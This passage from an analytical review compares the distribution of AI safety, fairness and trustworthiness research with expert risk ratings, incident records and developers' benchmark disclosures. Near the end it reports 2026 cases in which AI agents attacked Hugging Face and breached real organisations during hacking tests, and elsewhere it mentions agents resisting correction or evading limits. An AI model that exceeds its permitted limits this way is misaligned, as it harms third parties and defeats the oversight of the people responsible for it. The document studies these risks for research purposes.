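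They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, partly to catch preprints that the indexes omit. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow field. The remaining 383 papers address eight types of risk, which the table lists from most to least common.

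| Risk | What can go wrong | Typical research |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Errors in the data or unusual inputs mislead the system | Training on wrongly labelled examples |
| Lack of monitoring | People cannot see how the system works or what it is doing | Interpretability and explanation |
| Misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system should do, or cannot update it quickly | Removing one person's data from a trained model |
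| Lack of control | The system's goals differ from people's preferences | Learning goals from human feedback |
| Unsafe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error tries something dangerous | Keeping a robot within fixed limits while it learns |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters the inputs or training data on purpose | Training on altered examples |
| Changing conditions | The world stops resembling the training data | Adapting a model to a new setting |
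| Undesirable behaviour | An advanced agent resists correction or rewrites itself | Proofs about rational agents, and arguments about containing superintelligence |

Only some papers in the last and smallest group are directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of older safety engineering. Testing an agent in simulation before release, for example, is similar to using flight simulators in aviation.

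The review describes three drawbacks of equating AI safety with existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that the field deals only with extinction, and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. These concerns are plausible, but the review doesn't test them. It shows that much of the research concerns other risks, but finding out whether the narrow meaning discourages anyone would require a survey of researchers or the public.

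The search terms also influenced the result. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for that word was likely to produce a large group of papers on noise and outliers. Some of these papers concern older techniques, such as support vector machines, and would count as reliability research under a narrow definition. But the search had no term for expert systems, so it probably missed most of the rule-checking research of the 1980s and 1990s.

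The review also ends just before research on narrow-sense safety grew rapidly. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, 85% of the narrow-sense safety papers from 2020–2025 (1,862 of 2,182) appeared in 2024 or 2025, so a similar review today might find that work on highly capable systems makes up a larger share of the literature.

Silva and Oduro criticise the narrow definition but give reasons for using it in a count. It matches companies' policies and the field's own research agendas. It also avoids what Ren and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing", in which ordinary improvements are counted as safety. If a new method helps a classifier recognise blurred photographs, a broad count may record this product improvement as progress in safety. A narrow count also makes gaps easier to see. The 28 papers on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological weapons would be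 almost invisible among the 56,000 articles in a broad count.

Whether to count reliability research as safety research depends partly on whether today's problems resemble those of more capable systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that they overlap, because ideas such as adversarial robustness and corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction) apply to both. Separating the two kinds of research makes little sense if the methods that keep a warehouse robot within its limits also work on a far more capable system. But if that system could notice the limits and get around them, success with the robot would be weak evidence that the methods would keep the more capable system safe. Researchers can avoid the choice in their counts by reporting reliability as a separate class, which readers can add to safety or leave out.

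### When improving one property worsens another

Most classifications treat the areas as separate, but a change that improves one property of a system can worsen another. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs. They applied techniques that each targeted one property and measured the effect on the others. A dash in the table means that Stanford HAI gives no result.

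| Technique | Privacy | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Better | Worse | Worse | — | Worse, by up to 33 points |
| Training changes for fairness | — | Better on one data set | Worse | Worse | — |
| More varied training images, for robustness | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Better | Better | Better |

Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about one person from a model. This can be unfair to smaller groups, because the same noise distorts their results far more. Suppose two hospitals each publish the share of their patients who have Alzheimer's disease, and each adds 5 to its number of cases as noise. The first has 100 cases among 1,000 patients, so it reports 10.5% instead of 10%. The second has 5 cases among 50 patients, so it reports 20% instead of 10%.

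Wasif and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in federated learning, where institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data fared worse, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Two methods that use encryption instead of added noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

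A third study is weaker evidence of a trade-off. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models and found that GPT-4 scored best for robustness and accuracy, while Llama 2 7B scored best for avoiding toxic output. These models differ in many ways, so the scores do not show that making a model more robust would make it more toxic.

Stanford HAI writes in its highlights that techniques for improving one dimension "consistently degraded others". But in the face experiment it describes, the varied images improved explainability and accuracy and only slightly reduced privacy and fairness. The size of a trade-off depends on the method and the data. All the experiments concern specific tasks, so the results may not carry over to general-purpose systems.

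Research of this kind is hard to find in a classification that gives each paper one label. Göllner and colleagues would have to file the face experiment under only one of privacy, ethics, explainability or security. Silva and Oduro allowed a secondary subject, but only from the same class as the main one, so they could not label a paper as both privacy research, which is in ethics, and adversarial robustness research, which is in safety.

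Stanford HAI's count, which can put a paper under several headings, gives a rough idea of how common such overlaps are. At most 235 of its 1,521 papers (15%) came under more than one heading in 2025, compared with at most 18 of 329 (5%) in 2019. Overlap has probably increased, but a paper can mention both fairness and privacy without measuring how one affects the other.

Reviewers could record the pair of properties that each paper tests and whether the second improved or worsened. Seven areas make 21 pairs, so this would take more work than assigning a single label, but it would help people who build systems. If the bank tested its loan model for fairness in March and added differential privacy in April, its March result might no longer hold. The bank's engineers would need research on that pair, and they couldn't tell from separate totals for fairness and privacy whether any exists.

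### The setting in which people use a system

Whether a system is trustworthy can also depend on where people use it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers at the AIES and FAccT conferences study trustworthiness. The search found 241 articles from 2018 to 2025 that contain the word, excluding AIES 2025, whose proceedings were not yet available. The review kept the 43 that define, measure or model trustworthiness, or whose findings contribute directly to understanding it.

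Transparency is a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 of the 43 ethics papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and security in four. Safety is a dimension in three, although European and American guidelines treat it as part of trustworthiness. Safety papers, in turn, rarely mention the people whom ethics researchers study.

Mehrotra and colleagues also found that 34 of the 43 papers do not explicitly verify or validate trustworthiness. Of the nine that do, five use surveys. Some of the 34 are philosophical papers that have nothing to test, but only about a third of the 43 are normative, so at least about 20 of the 34 must be empirical.

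Many studies measure how much people trust a system, for example by asking them to rate it or by recording how often they follow its advice. These measures do not show whether the system deserves that trust. A loan officer may rely on a model that is wrong, as with the unsupported green tick. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that companies will correct misplaced trust themselves, because warning people that a product is mediocre would reduce its sales.

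They argue that researchers pay too little attention to who sets the criteria for trustworthiness, how trust changes after a failure, and how regulation and company management affect trust. For example, a rural clinic may need a diagnostic tool that works without an internet connection, while a large medical centre may care more about whether the tool works with its existing computers. "Reliable" can therefore mean different things in each place, and a count of papers that use the word doesn't distinguish between those meanings.

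The review covers a small and unusual set of papers. Its search would miss a thorough audit that never uses the word "trustworthiness". Mehrotra and colleagues also note that both conferences have drawn more heavily on Western institutions, and that their review leaves out the views of industry and policymakers. The figure of 34 in 43 describes how these two communities study trustworthiness and is not an estimate for AI assurance as a whole.

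Property-based classifications leave out tests under real conditions, which every setting needs. The lists are still defensible as guidance, because no list can include every setting and engineers need some general requirements that they can adapt to a clinic or a bank.

### Work outside the main conferences

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that safety research often appears first in preprints and that their review omits many of them. It also omits online forums where some safety researchers discuss their work, such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. One of the 11 works from which they followed citations, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is a preprint, so a count limited to conference papers would have missed it.

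Conference counts can also leave out some of the conferences' own papers. Silva and Oduro excluded the tracks for data sets and benchmarks, where researchers present new tests for AI systems. Their totals for evaluation, such as the 91 papers on harm evaluations, are therefore probably too low. The exclusion could affect their total for fairness as well, since researchers also build benchmarks for bias.

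The conference counts miss studies that companies publish only on their own websites. Adding these studies would introduce a different bias, because companies choose what to disclose. According to Stanford HAI, the leading developers usually report how capable their models are, but seldom report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' disclosure out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

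**Standards.** Committees that write standards do much assurance work without producing research papers, so paper counts don't include this work or measure its influence. In a survey that Stanford HAI reports, 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 33% named the NIST framework. A bank that never reads conference papers on fairness might still follow a standard that requires it to document its tests.

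**Other languages.** Even ETO, which has the largest corpus, counts only English-language safety articles. Chinese institutions publish heavily at English-language conferences. In 2025 they contributed to 812 of the responsible-AI papers in Stanford HAI's count, compared with 394 for American institutions. In 2024 the United States led by 788 to 322. The conference counts therefore include a lot of Chinese research, but they don't show how much more is published in Chinese or whether it concentrates on the same areas.

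Work on how AI performs in languages other than English is also easy to miss. Stanford HAI lists dozens of regional benchmarks, some released as public leaderboards or blog posts, which a search of conference proceedings would not find. These benchmarks can provide evidence about reliability and fairness. On a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning, for example, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect.

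Stanford HAI acknowledges that the six conferences it counts do not represent all responsible-AI research, but uses them because they give a consistent basis for following trends. The counts are a reliable guide to trends only if researchers keep sending a similar share of their work to conferences. If researchers completed 100 studies in one year and presented 60 at conferences, then completed 110 the next year and presented 44, the conference count would fall by 27% although research had grown by 10%.

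## Does the distribution of research match the risks?

The distribution of research seems to match the risks poorly in places. Experts rate dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks, but the main conferences publish few papers on them. The conferences publish far more on fairness and privacy, which are not on the experts' lists of top risks. Neglect may explain part of this mismatch, and part comes from how people count papers, define risks and record harm.

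### Small areas and neglected areas

A paper count can show that an area gets little research, but not that it is neglected. An area is neglected if one more study there would prevent more harm than one more study elsewhere. Suppose 400 papers deal with risk A, which costs $1 billion a year, and ten deal with risk B, which costs $50 million a year. If another study would cut either cost by 0.1%, it would save $1 million a year on A and only $50,000 on B, so it would be better to study A. But early studies often achieve more than later ones. If the eleventh study on B would cut its cost by 5%, it would save $2.5 million a year, more than another study on A, and B would be neglected.

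An area may also be small because its problem is solved or has disappeared. Papers on checking expert systems stop after 2015 in Batarseh and colleagues' table, probably because few developers still build such systems. A heavily researched problem may still be far from solved. Red-teaming is the second-largest safety subject in Silva and Oduro's count, with 422 papers, yet Stanford HAI reports that every model performed worse on the AILuminate safety benchmark when testers used adversarial prompts.

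Some results are hard to publish. If a team finds questions that get a language model to give useful instructions for growing a pathogen, it cannot responsibly publish the questions, and reviewers cannot check the result without them. The team might tell the developer or a government instead of submitting a paper. This could be one reason Silva and Oduro found only one paper on biorisk.

Companies also do research that outsiders never see. A developer that tests its model's hacking skills before release may publish a paragraph about the test, or nothing.

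Finally, a subject may have few papers because it matters little or because researchers have neglected it, and a paper count cannot show which. Evidence about importance has to come from elsewhere, such as expert judgement, records of harm, and the test results that developers choose to publish.

### Expert judgement

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks. The risks come from *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), which sorts the risks in existing frameworks into categories. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets experts correct a rating if they misread a definition, and it reduces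 the pressure to agree with famous colleagues. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. For example, an expert who gives the levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points puts the chance of catastrophic harm at 20%. The average severity for that answer is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45.

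Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five most severe risks under business as usual, followed by two others that stayed above 10% after mitigation.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe after mitigation |
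|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Environmental harm | 3.44 or lower | Above 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3.44 or lower | Above 10% | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception, weapons design and hacking, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI for those purposes. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and "power centralisation" means that power and wealth collect among the owners of powerful AI.

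Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance after mitigation. The order within the top five means little because the severity scores differ by only 0.05. The figure for environmental harm is also uncertain because it comes from only 34 experts. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level and acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below it.

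The probabilities are likely too high. The experts specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and they rated only their own subjects. Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although the tournaments defined catastrophe far more strictly, as about 800 million deaths.

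The scale defines a catastrophe as at least one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It calls a $100 billion loss "economic collapse", though that is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. According to Saeri and colleagues, some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. If experts added up losses over five years, such a risk would reach at least half the catastrophe threshold even if its annual damage didn't increase.

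The scale makes it much harder for discrimination to get a high rating. In the version that MIT FutureTech published with the results, "clear to systemic discrimination" is level 2, "minor", and a catastrophe requires systemic oppression at a global scale. If the bank's model systematically refused loans to women, that discrimination would rate as minor. Experts had to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm, so financial losses could raise the rating. Even so, the scale supports Silva and Oduro's complaint that definitions of catastrophe determine whose harm counts.

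The experts' ratings also do not cover harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low rating for AI welfare as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. Silva and Oduro count one paper on AI welfare, and we can't tell from the ratings whether that is too few.

### From risks to research subjects

The next table matches the seven risks to the nearest subjects in Silva and Oduro's classification of papers from 2020 to 2025.

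| Risk | Nearest subjects | Papers | Problem with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Dangerous-capability evaluations, control, deception, biorisk | 28 | Interpretability and alignment training may also help |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Biorisk | 1 | Red-teaming and safeguards also help to block harmful requests |
| Competitive dynamics | Policy and governance, strategy and forecasting | 27 | Papers on regulation may also be relevant |
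| Power centralisation | None | — | Economists and lawyers study it elsewhere |
| False information | Misinformation and public discourse | 187 | Experts rated unintended errors, which partly belong to reliability |
| Environmental harm | Environmental and societal impact | 33 | The heading also covers effects on society |
| Inequality and unemployment | Labour and data work | 58 | The heading also covers people who prepare training data |

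Competitive dynamics, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment, like the systemic risks in the International AI Safety Report, are mostly not properties of an AI system. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the study, says that guardrails on AI models alone may not solve structural problems, which may also need competition policy and labour protections. A study of how chatbots affect wages would normally go to an economics journal, so finding few such papers at the ten AI conferences would not show that the subject is neglected.

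Even among risks that do depend on the system, one method can help with several. A way to detect deception inside a model might reduce the danger from misaligned systems and also help an auditor, but Silva and Oduro would count the paper once, probably under interpretability. The risks also overlap, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding up the papers for each risk would therefore count some work twice and miss other work.

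The comparison with fairness is clearer, because the experts rated two closely related risks, unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups. Fairness has 1,778 papers, but neither risk is among the five most severe or the five that stayed above 10% after mitigation. Privacy, the next largest ethics subject, is also missing from both lists.

The ratings still cannot show where new research would help most, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. A risk that stays high after mitigation may need new methods, or research may be able to do little about it. An expert they quote calls power centralisation stubborn because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it, and better test methods would not change that.

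### Recorded harm

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Human editors review each submission, which improves the quality of the records but slows their work. The database over-represents cases that English-language media cover or that attract wide attention, so harm in less accessible regions is probably missing.

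The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search news in many languages, suggests that the database misses many incidents. The monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Over six months it averaged 326 a month, about 11 times the database's rate for 2025. Part of the gap is because the monitor counts a broader range of events as incidents. Both sources depend on someone noticing the harm and making it public.

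The 55% rise in the database between 2024 and 2025 could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more reporting. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey also surveyed businesses. The share that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those businesses, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These results give some support to a real increase in incidents, but suggest that it occurred within a constant share of businesses.

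The AI Index does not break the incidents down by type, so the totals cannot show whether researchers study the right kinds of harm. It describes three cases from 2025:

- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic and violent messages after an update relaxed its safety filters.
- Fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him. Some sent money.
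- After the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy, criminals set up convincing copies of its website and stole customers' payment details.

Two of the three examples are frauds, and Silva and Oduro's classification has no separate heading for fraud. Three chosen examples are weak evidence of how common fraud is among the 362 incidents, but they show a kind of harm that readers could easily overlook in the counts of papers.

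Incident records also over-represent harm that victims can recognise. A customer of the false Joann website eventually notices the missing money, but a woman wrongly denied a loan by the bank's model has no way to know that it denies other women in the same way, so she has nothing to report. Discrimination may therefore be much more common than any incident database shows.

The records are less useful for checking estimates of rare disasters. If the experts are right that a risk has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, there is a 90% chance that the records will contain no such catastrophe by then. An empty record would fit both their estimate and one a hundred times lower.

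In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills, according to METR, which evaluates AI systems (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

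These cases are too recent to be included in the annual totals above. They are closely related to control research, on which Silva and Oduro counted two papers.

### What developers report

If developers published results on the same safety, fairness and security tests, outsiders could see which properties the developers check. Stanford HAI looked for such results for seven leading models, one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The main benchmarks in its comparison are listed below.

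| Benchmark | Property, according to Stanford HAI | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Fairness and bias | Whether stereotypes influence a model's answers |
| HarmBench | Security | Whether attacks make a model carry out harmful requests |
| StrongREJECT | Security | Whether attempts to get round a refusal produce useful harmful answers |
| Cybench | Security | Whether a model can solve hacking exercises |
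| WMDP | Security | Whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make weapons |
| SimpleQA | Factuality and truthfulness | Whether a model answers short factual questions correctly |
| MakeMePay | Autonomy and human agency | Whether a model can persuade another to give it money |

Developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of those in the comparison, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT. By contrast, almost all the developers report tests of general ability, such as MMLU, which consists of exam questions in many subjects, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair software.

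A developer may have tested a property without publishing the result. Stanford HAI notes that developers conduct internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, but seldom disclose them in a form that allows comparison. A missing fairness score is especially hard to interpret, because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Resistance to attacks is relevant to almost any chatbot, so missing results there are harder to justify.

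Results are scarce for every property, so they give little sign of which property developers consider most important. A large research area may still have little effect on what companies publish. Fairness has more papers than any other subject group in Silva and Oduro's count, and BBQ has existed since 2021, yet most of these developers do not report a BBQ score.

All four security benchmarks concern misuse or the skills that make misuse dangerous. None tests whether an outsider could steal the model or tamper with its training data, so a developer could report results on all four without providing any evidence about the security of its own system.

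Independent tests fill some of the gaps, particularly on factuality, but they give very different impressions. The 15 models that Stanford HAI lists introduced false information into 1.8% to 5.4% of their summaries of news articles. On AA-Omniscience, which asks 6,000 questions in fields such as law and health, hallucination rates across 26 models ranged from 22% to 94%. The scales are not comparable, and the tasks differ, since a model can check a summary against the article but has to answer most factual questions from what it learned in training. Someone who saw only the first test might conclude that research had nearly solved the problem.

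### Where the yardsticks agree and conflict

Misuse is prominent in expert surveys, incident records and benchmarks. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to choose up to three main concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Two of the three incidents that Stanford HAI describes are frauds, and most of the security benchmarks test for harmful requests or skills. However, the recorded cases are ordinary crimes rather than the weapons and large attacks that experts mainly worry about. Red-teaming and safeguards together have 546 papers, so research on misuse is not scarce overall, but published work on its extreme forms is. Biorisk, for example, has only one paper.

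Experts and businesses are also concerned about false information. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, the highest share for any risk. It is unclear whether research matches that concern, because much of the work on accuracy belongs to the reliability class, for which Silva and Oduro give no total.

The measures of risk differ most from the paper counts on fairness. Fairness has the most papers, but it is missing from the experts' top risks, and only 30% of the surveyed businesses considered equity and fairness a relevant risk. The agreement between these measures is weak evidence that researchers study fairness too much, because each one probably understates this kind of harm. Systemic discrimination counts as minor on the experts' scale, incident records miss people who never learn why a system refused them, and a business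 may see unfairness as less of a risk than an error that it has to pay for.

Dangerous capabilities and control have the strongest case for being considered neglected. Experts rank dangerous capabilities highest, the 2026 cases show that agents can already act outside their permitted limits, and technical research could plausibly help. Companies may do much of this work privately, which would make the subject less neglected than the paper counts suggest. But private work can only partly serve as assurance, because a regulator who cannot see a developer's tests has to take the developer's word that they were adequate.
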